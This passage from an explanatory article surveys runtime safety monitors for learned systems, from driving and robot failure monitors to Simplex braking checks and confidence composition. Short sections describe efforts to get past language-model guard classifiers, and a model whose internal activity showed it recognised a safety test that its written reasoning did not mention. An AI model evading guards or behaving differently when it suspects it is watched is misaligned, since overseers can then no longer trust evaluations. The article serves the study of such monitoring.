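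A single image may not be enough to show that conditions have changed. *SafeML* instead compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. Before deployment, a program records how the values of each input feature, such as brightness, are distributed in the training data. In operation, it collects inputs in a buffer, works out their distribution and measures the distance between the two. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

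*D* = max |*F*train(*x*) − *F*field(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of samples with a value of *x* or less, and the maximum is over all values of *x*. If 20% of the training images are darker than some level and 70% of tonight's images are, the distance is at least 0.5. The monitor uses the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The system continues while the estimate is high, and a person or another controller takes over if it is low. If there are too few samples, the monitor collects more.

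The early tests were mixed. In one, the method overestimated accuracy most for the classifier that most needed a monitor. That classifier could only separate classes with a straight line, and the test used an artificial dataset whose two classes no straight line can separate. In the worst of ten rounds it was right 51% of the time, little better than guessing, but the method estimated its accuracy at 77% using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and 99% using another distance measure. For a decision tree that was right about 99% of the time even in its worst round, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 93%.

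The buffer is also a limitation. If it holds 100 images and the camera supplies ten a second, the car drives for ten seconds before the first estimate. That may be soon enough to notice that fog has come down, but it doesn't help when the car misses a single pedestrian.

### Comparing internal activity with training

A monitor can also check whether the network is responding to an image in a familiar way. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) worked with a common type of artificial neuron that is "on" if its output is above zero and "off" otherwise. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again. For each image it classified correctly, they recorded which neurons near the network's output were on, and stored these patterns separately for each class.

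In operation, the monitor compares the current pattern with those stored for the class the network has chosen, and raises an alarm if none match. Requiring an exact match is strict, so engineers can allow a few neurons to differ. With one difference allowed, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column of the table combines that error rate with their results.

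| Differences allowed | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With two differences allowed, the monitor very rarely raises an alarm, and almost a third of its alarms are correct, but it misses five out of six errors. A similar monitor for stop signs, with three differences allowed, raised an alarm on 4.58% of images, and the network was wrong on more than half of those images.

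Cheng and colleagues argue that this kind of monitor is easier to certify than one that uses a second neural network. If it reports a new pattern, the pattern is guaranteed to be new, but the network being watched hasn't necessarily made an error. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that stores only the lowest and highest values each neuron reached in training. An engineer could read every line of such a monitor's code, even though its limits come from data. Learned monitors therefore vary widely in how much of them an assessor can inspect.

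### Learning to predict failures

Unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error, so some developers train a monitor on errors directly. In the usual method, which Rahman and colleagues describe, developers collect cases in which the main network succeeded and cases in which it failed, then train a second network to tell them apart. But a good network seldom fails, so there are few failures to learn from.

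Vardal and colleagues get round this by damaging the inputs on purpose. Their method has seven steps:

1. Identify conditions that could harm the network's performance, and find a way to simulate them.
2. Apply them to clean data at several strengths, in every combination.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on each damaged dataset.
4. Label each dataset with a safety level according to that accuracy.
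5. Divide the labelled data into training and test sets.
6. Train the monitor to predict the safety level from the input.
7. Test it.

They tried this on a classifier that recognises seven German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. To simulate haze, they mixed a uniform colour into each pixel:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

where *x* is the original pixel, *C* is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength. To simulate a greasy or wet lens, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. With five strengths of haze and five of blur there were 25 combinations, and 4,110 photographs became 102,750.

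The classifier was at least 70% accurate on 15 of the 25 datasets, which were labelled as safe for normal driving. It scored between 40% and 70% on seven, where the car would have to limit its speed, and below 40% on the other three, where the car would have to stop or hand over to a person. The finished monitor, itself a neural network, gave the right label for 92% of the test images.

That figure should be compared with 60%, the score a monitor would get by always answering "normal driving", since 15 of the 25 datasets carried that label. Each photograph also appeared in 25 versions, which the researchers shuffled before splitting them into training and test sets, so the monitor had almost certainly trained on other versions of the photographs in its test. The haze and blur were synthetic, at strengths already used in its training.

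The labels are a deeper limitation because each one applies to a whole dataset. A sharp photograph is labelled "normal driving" even if the classifier misreads it, and a blurred one may be labelled "stop" even if the classifier reads it correctly. The monitor therefore learns to recognise bad conditions, not individual misreadings. Even when the monitor correctly reports normal conditions, the classifier may misread up to 30% of signs. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of the method and say that realistic conditions would need more factors.

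Robots are a better source of real failures, because a robot arm in a laboratory can drop a cup many times without hurting anyone. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on successful and failed attempts by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The detector uses the model's internal activity to estimate the likelihood of failure as a single number. The researchers tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the robot's next action will lead to, so that the warning can come before the action.

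Some monitors don't need examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, which requires only successful runs and a description of the task. One part checks whether the robot's planned movements are consistent from one moment to the next. This can catch erratic behaviour, but not a robot that has stopped making progress while its plans remain consistent. *Sentinel* therefore also uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to assess from video whether the task is moving forward.

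*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a monitor's results can fall between simulation and a real robot. The monitor separates a model's internal activity into named features, such as "gripper closing next", and learns how they behave before a failure. On four simulated tasks with one robot model, it caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm on 3% of successful attempts. On a real arm running the same type of model, the main version's results were compatible with chance. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. When the robot had to stack two cups in a third, that version caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing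 attempt after about two seconds.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies a language model's inputs, outputs, or both. Its developers decide what it should block, such as help with making biological weapons, and train it on examples of allowed and forbidden text. When a user sends a request, the guard gives it a label or a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses the request or stops the answer. Checking the answer as well can catch a dangerous reply to a request that looked harmless.

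A list of forbidden words would be a poor substitute for a learned monitor. A nursing student and a would-be attacker may both ask how a disease spreads, and an attacker can avoid the obvious words by using code or another language. The monitor has to judge what the text means, which takes the same kind of skill the main model uses. Its score may look like a probability, but it may not be calibrated.

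People also search for inputs that guards will miss, a problem that road-sign monitors usually don't have. A guard that catches 99% of forbidden requests in a fixed test may do much worse once someone finds and shares a reliable way past it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has offered rewards to outsiders who find ways around its guards, and it aimed to build an internal method at least as good at this as all the participants together. In October 2026, it reported meeting that goal with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Such tests measure how hard a guard is to evade, but they don't prove that nobody can evade it.

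### Reading a language model's internal activity

A monitor that reads only text can miss problems the text doesn't reveal, and this limitation matters more with newer models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

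The simplest tool for reading internal activity is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model that has three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average each neuron's values, which might give the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text, a monitor can multiply each neuron's value by the matching number and add up the products. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.70, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores about 0.04, so the first text is probably about cats. A safety monitor would replace the cat texts with examples of something like deception.

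A probe can find only what its developers thought to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead translate a model's internal activity into ordinary English. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part turns the activity into a text description, and the other reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two parts together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

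Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model refused and wrote nothing to suggest it might be in a test, but the translated activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, while its written reasoning seldom mentioned this. A reader of the text alone would have missed this information. But the training rewards descriptions from which the second part can rebuild the activity, and a description can allow that without being accurate in every detail.

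According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based partly on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So for now, one of the companies furthest ahead with this kind of monitor uses it alongside other safeguards.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a learned monitor on public roads. In August 2026, the company published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which describes an "independent onboard validation layer". This separate AI system checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against hard physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

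Waymo argues for the layer on the grounds that a single network that turns pixels into steering commands is too hard to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

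The August post says that the car has cameras, LiDAR and radar, but not which of them the validation layer uses, what data Waymo trained the layer on, or whether the layer shares any models with the driving software. *Demonstrably Safe AI*, an earlier post, says that Waymo's main model produces both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and that the model's explicit list of objects and road features helps with safety checks in the car. The layer therefore seems to rely at least partly on what the driving software has perceived. Neither post says whether the layer has another source of information. Without one, it would approve a path straight through a cyclist the software had failed to detect.

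*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires a majority of separate AI perception systems to confirm each object within a zone around the car. The zone changes with the car's speed and steering. Requiring a majority helps only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

Waymo also gives no figures for how often the validation layer intervenes, how often it does so unnecessarily, or how many hazards it misses. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, which is strong evidence about the whole system. But nobody outside Waymo can tell from that figure how much the layer contributes.

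### A second model that nobody can verify

Defenders of a learned monitor can accept that nobody will prove it perfect. They answer the objection that it only adds a second unverifiable model to the first by comparing it with having no check at all. The LiDAR braking rule catches no misread signs, however good the proof behind it. A monitor that catches some of these errors is better than one that catches none, and developers can measure how many it catches.

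*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports tests of a car in 54 simulated driving scenarios. With perfect information about its surroundings, the car was safe in all of them. With a learned perception system, it crashed or left its lane in 45. The researchers then added a module that uses past data to work out which real situations could have produced the perception system's output. With the module, the car was safe in 33 of those 45 scenarios and remained safe in the other nine. In the 12 scenarios where it still failed, the real situation lay outside the range that the data had suggested.

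Coverage is 73%. If the 45 failures were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 84%. Ahmed and colleagues' best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, for which the interval would be about 43% to 90%. Neither figure comes close to what assessors claim for a reactor protection system, but both are evidence of real benefit in the test conditions. They don't show what would happen on another road or with another robot.

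"Better than none" also depends on false alarms. A monitor reduces total harm only if

*c* × *f* × *H* > *r* × *h*

where *c* is its coverage, *f* is the rate of dangerous failures, *H* is the harm from each one, *r* is the rate of false alarms and *h* is the harm from each of those. Suppose the monitored system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor averts 70% of these failures, but it also makes the car stop for no reason once every 100 hours. That is about 143 needless stops for every failure averted. The monitor is worth having if a needless stop does less than 1/143 of the harm of a dangerous failure. In a car park that is very likely, but on a motorway it may not be.

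Most evaluations measure how well a monitor predicts failure, and few directly measure whether intervening helps. *RESCUE* (2026) offers a more useful test for robots. It restores a robot to an earlier state and measures whether intervening from there reduces the effort needed to finish the task. An accurate alarm scores badly if the robot can no longer recover or would have recovered by itself.

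Engineers can use a learned monitor alongside a simple one. If either can make the car brake and neither can override the other, the learned monitor can catch some misread signs while the LiDAR check still guards against obstacles. However, the car will also brake for false alarms from either monitor.

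## The case for a rule-based monitor that uses some learned outputs

The LiDAR braking check can't recognise objects. This simplicity lets engineers prove what it will detect, but it also makes the check brake for a car parked in the next lane. One proposed compromise keeps the hand-written rule in charge of braking but lets it use selected outputs of the learned system it watches. Bansal and colleagues developed this idea in May 2026 as Synergistic Simplex, which builds on Perception Simplex, their earlier design for the LiDAR check.

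### What the LiDAR check is certain to detect

Perception Simplex relies on a proof in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) about which obstacles its check can't miss. For example, suppose the lowest beams in a vertical column of LiDAR reflections hit flat road and the next two hit the upright back of a parked car. The slope between the two points on the car is 90 degrees, and the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the car is a smaller angle, α. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90° − α. At least one of those changes must be 45 degrees or more, well above the program's 10-degree threshold, so two beams on the car are always enough to detect it.

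The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them. Bansal and colleagues calculated the minimum height at each distance and fitted a straight line that never falls below it. This gives the condition

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and the program's settings. Once a regulator decides how small an obstacle the car must detect, the condition gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain. The braking formula then turns that distance into the safe top speed.

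A better LiDAR raises the maximum safe speed. The simulated sensor had 32 lasers, while the one used for the real recordings had 64 and could detect half-metre obstacles up to 75 metres away. With the same brakes, a car with the 64-laser sensor could drive at about 33 m/s, nearly twice the simulated car's limit, and still stop for an obstacle of that height. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the condition to air taxis.

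The proof requires clear air, an obstacle wide enough for a beam to hit (about 18 centimetres at 75 metres), and at least one reflection from the road in front of the obstacle. It covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full program then groups the points and filters out noise. Bansal and colleagues leave the analysis of those steps to future work, so the proof doesn't rule out that the filter discards a real obstacle.

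### The cost of a single response

Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only by braking to a full stop, even if the obstacle is in the next lane. In a 2022 simulation with no injected faults, the car drove past an obstacle in an adjacent lane and slowed noticeably only once, when the monitor's check detected the obstacle before the driving model did. The amount of unnecessary braking in traffic would therefore depend on how often a driving model misses obstacles the car doesn't need to stop for.

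Synergistic Simplex tries to reduce this drawback by sending information from the check to the learned planner and from the learned system to the check.

### Letting the planner try again

In Perception Simplex, the car brakes as soon as a plan fails the safety check. In Synergistic Simplex, the check first sends the planner the constraint that the plan broke, for example an obstacle 30 metres ahead in this lane. The planner then generates a new plan, such as a lane change. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise.

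The safety proof works like the one for the original Simplex rule, except that the car may also follow a new plan that has passed the check. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe plan and that braking is still safe whenever the car falls back on it.

That second assumption needs care, because the proof treats the car's situation as fixed while the planner works, but a real car keeps moving. If the planner takes half a second to reply and the check holds off the brakes in the meantime, the safe top speed falls from 17.7 to about 14.4 m/s, with the other figures from the 2022 simulation unchanged. Engineers can avoid this loss by having the check send the constraint well before the last moment for braking.

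Bansal and colleagues tested this link in nuPlan, a driving simulator whose planner accepts outside constraints. The learned system missed an obstacle in the car's lane, but the car still finished its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). They compare this with a different simulator and driving model, in which the car never finished because it always stopped behind the obstacle. Because the two setups also used different planners, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the link. They also note that the link helped only when the planner began its lane change early enough.

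### Letting the check use learned lanes

The second link is more controversial, because safety standards generally keep unverified information out of a safety function. The check uses the lane boundaries estimated by the learned system to sort missed obstacles into three zones. It brakes as before for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away.

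Bansal and colleagues model the software as a graph to decide when such borrowing is safe. Each node is a function, such as the lane detector or the planner. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first, and a fault in the first passes to the second with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and they all lead eventually to the planner. Whether the check may borrow a function's output depends on where that function sits relative to the learned obstacle detector.

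A function is independent of the obstacle detector if no chain of arrows connects the two in either direction. Bansal and colleagues classify lane detection as independent and allow the check to use it. The table gives the probability of an unsafe plan. In it, *f1* is the probability that a lane fault misleads the planner, *f2* is the probability that an obstacle-detection fault misleads the planner, and *f3* is the probability that a lane fault misleads the check.

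| What has failed | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | *f2* | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detector only | *f1* | *f1* | *f1* |
| Both | *f1* + *f2* − *f1f2* | *f1* | *f1* + *f2f3* − *f1f2f3* |

The theorem in the first row permits the link because it establishes that, if the lanes are right, a missed obstacle causes no harm, just as in Perception Simplex. In the last row, the link makes the system less safe than Perception Simplex. Suppose the driving model misses a car parked in its own lane and also places the lane line on the wrong side of it. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. With *f1* = 0.2, *f2* = 0.9 and *f3* = 0.5, the probability of an unsafe plan is 92% with no monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal,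 but it is marginal only if *f2* or *f3* is small.

They answer that a car that misidentifies its lanes is in danger whatever the check does, since it might drift into oncoming traffic. Perception Simplex never guaranteed safety in that case, just as it didn't if the brakes failed. So, they argue, making the check depend on lane detection does not weaken the guarantee.

A function is upstream of the learned obstacle detector if its output feeds into the detector, directly or through other functions. For example, a program that cleans up the sensor data before detection is upstream. Under Perception Simplex, a fault in that program may cause the detector to miss an obstacle, but the check still finds it. If the check used the same cleaned-up data, one fault could cause both to miss the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore forbid the check from using the output of any upstream function.

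Downstream functions, such as the planner, depend on the obstacle detector. Feeding their output back to the check would create a loop, which the model can't represent because it doesn't include time. Bansal and colleagues leave this case out but don't claim it is unsafe.

In both the permitted and forbidden cases, the car is safe if the borrowed output is right, and at risk if that output and the obstacle detector are both wrong. The cases differ in what Perception Simplex guaranteed before the link existed. It guaranteed safety against upstream faults, so borrowing from upstream weakens that guarantee, but it didn't guarantee safety against lane faults, because they could mislead the planner directly. The permission therefore depends on *f1* being greater than zero.

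### The tests in CARLA

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, another driving simulator, using a learned driving model called TransFuser++. They compared the model alone, the model with Perception Simplex, and the model with the lane link. Each drove ten times towards a parked obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in a neighbouring lane, for a total of 60 runs. All runs were in clear weather with no other traffic.

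To simulate the model missing an obstacle, the researchers recorded its driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place, so the model alone could not react to it.

| Obstacle | Design | Runs with a collision | Runs that finished | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | Model alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Own lane | Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
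| Own lane | With lane link | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Neighbouring lane | Model alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Neighbouring lane | Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Neighbouring lane | With lane link | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

A run ended early if the car braked to a stop. The lane link raised the number of finished runs from one to seven out of ten. If the two designs were equally likely to finish, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably real in this scene, but ten repeats of one scene are weak evidence about other roads. Bansal and colleagues attribute the remaining emergency stops to lane estimates that put the obstacle slightly inside the car's own lane.

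The two links have never run together in one car, even in simulation. TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from the check, so the evidence for each link comes only from its own simulator.

### Three assumptions about the road and the car

The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move. It also holds for obstacles moving away, since the car then has more room to stop, and Bansal and colleagues argue that this covers motorways with a barrier between the two directions. But a car limited to 64 km/h is too slow for most motorways, so using the guarantee there would require a LiDAR with a longer guaranteed range. The argument also doesn't cover a vehicle that cuts in from the side.

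The second assumption is that every sensor works. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Such a fault matters more once the check combines obstacles detected by LiDAR with lanes estimated partly from camera images. At 21 metres ahead, a two-degree error moves a point sideways by about 0.7 metres, which could put the edge of a parked car in the wrong lane.

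The third assumption is that the lanes are correct. Bansal and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it never covered lane faults. They are right about the theorem, but a passenger would want to know how often the car leaves the conditions in which it applies.

### Two outputs of one network

The lanes and the obstacle list in the CARLA test both come from TransFuser++. Its predecessor, described in *TransFuser* (2022), uses one set of layers to turn camera and LiDAR data into an internal top-down map of the scene. Separate final layers then use this map to draw the lane markings and locate other vehicles. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger used the same design for TransFuser++ in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). They trained the shared layers on all the perception tasks at once, then trained the whole network again with the driving outputs included.

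The lane and obstacle outputs satisfy the definition of independence because neither feeds the other. The definition only rules out a directed path between two functions, so it allows them to have a common source, which in this case is most of the network.

Whether the link is allowed then depends on what counts as the lane detector. If the lane detector includes the shared layers, part of it is upstream of the obstacle detector. A fault in those layers could hide a parked car and move the lane line at the same time. This is the danger that led Bansal and colleagues to forbid upstream borrowing, except that the fault reaches the check through the lane output instead of directly.

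Suppose instead that the lane detector is only the last few layers, which draw the lane map. TransFuser plans its path from the shared layers, not from that map, which is a side output that improves training. A fault in the last layers alone would leave the driving unchanged, so *f1* would be zero. Perception Simplex would then be safe even if the lane map and the obstacle detector both failed, and the new link would remove that protection.

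This also weakens the comparison with brakes. A car can't stop without brakes, but this network could stay in its lane while mapping the lanes wrongly. Jaeger and colleagues show a case of the reverse, in which TransFuser mapped the road quite accurately but planned a path into the opposing lane.

The theorem still holds, because it guarantees safety only when the lanes are correct. But the label "independent" doesn't show that the lanes are likely to be correct when the obstacle detector is wrong, which is the only time the check needs them.

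The CARLA runs can't settle this. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands, which left the shared layers undisturbed, so the lane output could work normally in every run. Jaeger and colleagues' own tests don't help much either, because the lanes in those tests contained no stationary obstacles.

Experiments on other networks suggest that a failure can spread through shared layers, though not always equally in both directions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) made tiny changes to camera images to fool one output of a network with shared layers. When they attacked the output that labels road, lanes and vehicles, its score fell by 86.8% and the object detector's fell by 37.6%. When they attacked the object detector in the same way, its score fell by 39.8% but the labelling score fell by only 5.1%.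 The second result is encouraging and more relevant here, because the check needs accurate lanes when object detection has failed. But the labelling score is an average over several categories, so lane accuracy could have fallen further than the score did. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that fooling several outputs at once is harder than fooling one. Both papers concern deliberate attacks, and ordinary faults may behave differently.

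Other systems have the same problem as TransFuser++. According to *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), networks with several lightweight outputs are popular because time and computing power are tightly limited. *RMT-PPAD* (2025), for example, presents a single model that finds objects, drivable road and lane lines.

Engineers could train a separate network for the lanes, which would take more computing. It would share no layers with the obstacle detector but would still use the same sensors. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors and four separate models that map lanes and road edges, all using cameras and LiDAR. In simulated snow, the mapping models' accuracy scores fell from 62–74 to 19–24. Bad weather and sensor faults also made the object detectors perform worse. A separate lane network could therefore still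 fail in the same snowstorm as the obstacle detector.

A more cautious rule would let the check use learned lanes only when another source, such as a stored map or the paths of vehicles ahead, supports them. If the sources disagreed, the check would brake as before. The car would again make some needless stops, but a single wrong lane line could no longer cancel the braking.

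## The case for a monitor that reports its confidence

The LiDAR check either brakes or doesn't. If a few scattered reflections could be a small obstacle or noise, the check has to treat them as one or the other, and its output doesn't show that the decision was close. People who want monitors to report their confidence argue that this discards information the car could use to choose what to do next.

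*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes two views of safety. On the "binary" view, engineers work out the limits within which a system is safe, then operate it confidently inside them. Bensalem and colleagues think this may work mainly for traditional systems with simple, predictable behaviour. They favour the "probabilistic" view that the limits of a complex AI system are too blurred to draw exactly, so engineers should estimate how likely each outcome is.

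### When to intervene

Let *p* be the probability that the monitored system is about to cause harm, *cf* the cost of a false alarm and *cm* the cost of a missed hazard. Assume for now that intervening always averts the hazard. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *cf*, because it does harm only if nothing was wrong. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *cm*. Intervening is therefore better when

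*p* > *cf* / (*cf* + *cm*)

If a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is a 0.1% chance of danger. A monitor that reports "safe, 99%" is reporting a 1% chance of danger, ten times the threshold, so the car should brake even though the "safe" verdict is very probably right.

The threshold depends on the situation. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless emergency stop might do 111 units of harm instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 10%. At a 2% chance of danger, the car should brake in a car park but not on the motorway. A monitor with one built-in threshold will get one of these cases wrong. Engineers could build in several thresholds, but the monitor would need information about the traffic behind, and they would have to revise it whenever their estimates of the harms changed. If the monitor reports *p*, they need to change only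 the rule that acts on the number.

The threshold also depends on how well the fallback works. If braking would avert only half of the hazards, perhaps because the alarm tends to come late, the threshold in the first example doubles to about 0.2%.

### Responses between carrying on and stopping

A probability is more useful when the car has more than two options. Suppose an unaddressed hazard causes a loss of 1,000. Slowing down causes a loss of 1 from the delay and reduces the loss from a hazard to 200. Stopping causes a loss of 20 and prevents the loss from a hazard altogether.

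| Response | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 1% | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000*p* | 10 | below 0.125% |
| Slow down | 1 + 200*p* | 3 | 0.125% to 9.5% |
| Stop | 20 | 20 | above 9.5% |

At a 1% chance of danger, slowing down is much better than carrying on or stopping. A monitor that could only report "carry on" or "stop" could not trigger a slowdown. A verdict with more levels would help, and Vardal and colleagues' road-sign monitor already has three. But its developers fixed the boundaries between the levels when they labelled the training data, so if the consequences of each action changed, they might have to relabel the data and retrain the monitor.

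A software agent can often wait, so asking a person is a practical middle option. An agent about to delete a folder can pause for a few minutes while someone looks at the command. If a reviewer has time for 20 requests a day, the monitor's scores can also determine which 20 to send. The scores don't have to be calibrated for this, as long as they rank riskier actions higher.

The cost calculations require a calibrated monitor. If a monitor reports a 0.05% chance of danger when the true figure is 1%, the car will carry on when it should slow down.

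### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

A safety proof applies only while its assumptions hold. The proof of the simple braking rule, for example, assumed that the distance reading was right and that the brakes delivered 5 m/s². Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, a paper from 2022, propose monitoring such assumptions while the system runs. Their method, CoCo, has three steps:

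1. Engineers prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, and write a logical formula for which assumptions must hold together.
2. They build a separate monitor for each assumption. Each one reports the probability that its assumption holds.
3. They combine these probabilities into a single figure, the chance that the proof applies at that moment.

Raw outputs from such monitors are often badly calibrated, so the second step includes a correction called Platt scaling. If a monitor reports *m*, the corrected value is

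*m*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* × log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) + *d*))

Engineers choose *c* and *d* to fit recorded cases in which they know whether the assumption held. With *c* = −0.5 and *d* = 0, a report of 90% becomes 75%. Engineers can also penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence when they fit *c* and *d*.

Suppose the proof needs two assumptions, and their monitors report 0.95 and 0.90. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. It is lowest when the assumptions never fail together, because the chance that at least one fails is then 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. It is highest when the first fails only if the second does. Littlewood and Povyakalo added doubts in the same way for reactor protection.

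Independence makes little difference here because both numbers are high. If the reports were 0.6 and 0.5, the product would be 0.30, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

Some proofs need only one of two assumptions to hold, for example that sensor A works or that sensor B works. If each sensor has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that treating assumptions as independent may not be cautious when they share a cause of failure. That mistake is dangerous in proofs of this kind because it overstates the chance that at least one assumption holds.

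### When the combined figure can be trusted

If the system is proven safe whenever the assumptions hold, it is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. A figure that doesn't overstate the chance of the assumptions holding therefore doesn't overstate the chance of safety either.

The harder task is to keep the combined figure from overstating the chance that the assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the overstatement for two assumptions that must both hold. Their proof requires three conditions, including that each monitor's calibration error has a known maximum and that the assumptions are independent of each other once the combined figure is known.

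The third is that each monitor's output already contains all the information about its assumption, so the combined figure adds nothing. Suppose the first monitor's reports of 0.95 are right on average, but its assumption holds only 80% of the time when the second monitor reports 0.90. Then the chance that both assumptions hold could be as low as 0.70, even though each monitor is perfectly calibrated when tested alone.

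If all three conditions hold and the combined figure is *x*, the true probability is at least

(*x* − *e1*) × (*x* − *e2*)

where *e1* and *e2* are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and a negative bracket counts as zero. With errors of up to five percentage points each, a combined figure of 0.855 guarantees only about 0.65. The limit is more pessimistic than it has to be, because it allows for both monitors reporting values as low as 0.855, and two such values would multiply to only 0.73. But the gap is a warning against reading the combined figure as if it were itself proved. Ruchkin and colleagues leave three or more assumptions to future work.

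A monitor's confidence figure can also be too low. If the system usually stays safe when an assumption fails, the monitor will raise many false alarms. Engineers therefore have to choose assumptions whose failure usually means danger, which gets harder as the proof covers less of the system's safe behavior.

### Tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested CoCo on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The first was a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They counted a run as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The proof assumed the gentler of two hills and certain combinations of starting position and sensor error. They ran this simulation 2,002 times.

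In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated the vehicle's position and heading, and the probability that they lay in the region the proof covered. The other checked whether the last four readings fitted the model of how the vehicle moves. Each of the 194 runs had a 33% chance that a stuck fin would limit the vehicle's turning.

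The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor reports higher confidence at a randomly chosen safe moment than at a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average error is the average gap between the reported confidence and how often the system was actually safe. The worst overstatement is the most that confidence exceeded that frequency in any of ten confidence bands, such as 80–90%. The last two measures are in percentage points.

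| System | Monitor | Ranking score | Average error | Worst overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | First alone | 0.70 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Car | Second alone | 0.67 | 24.1 | 43.6 |
| Car | Product of the two | 0.78 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
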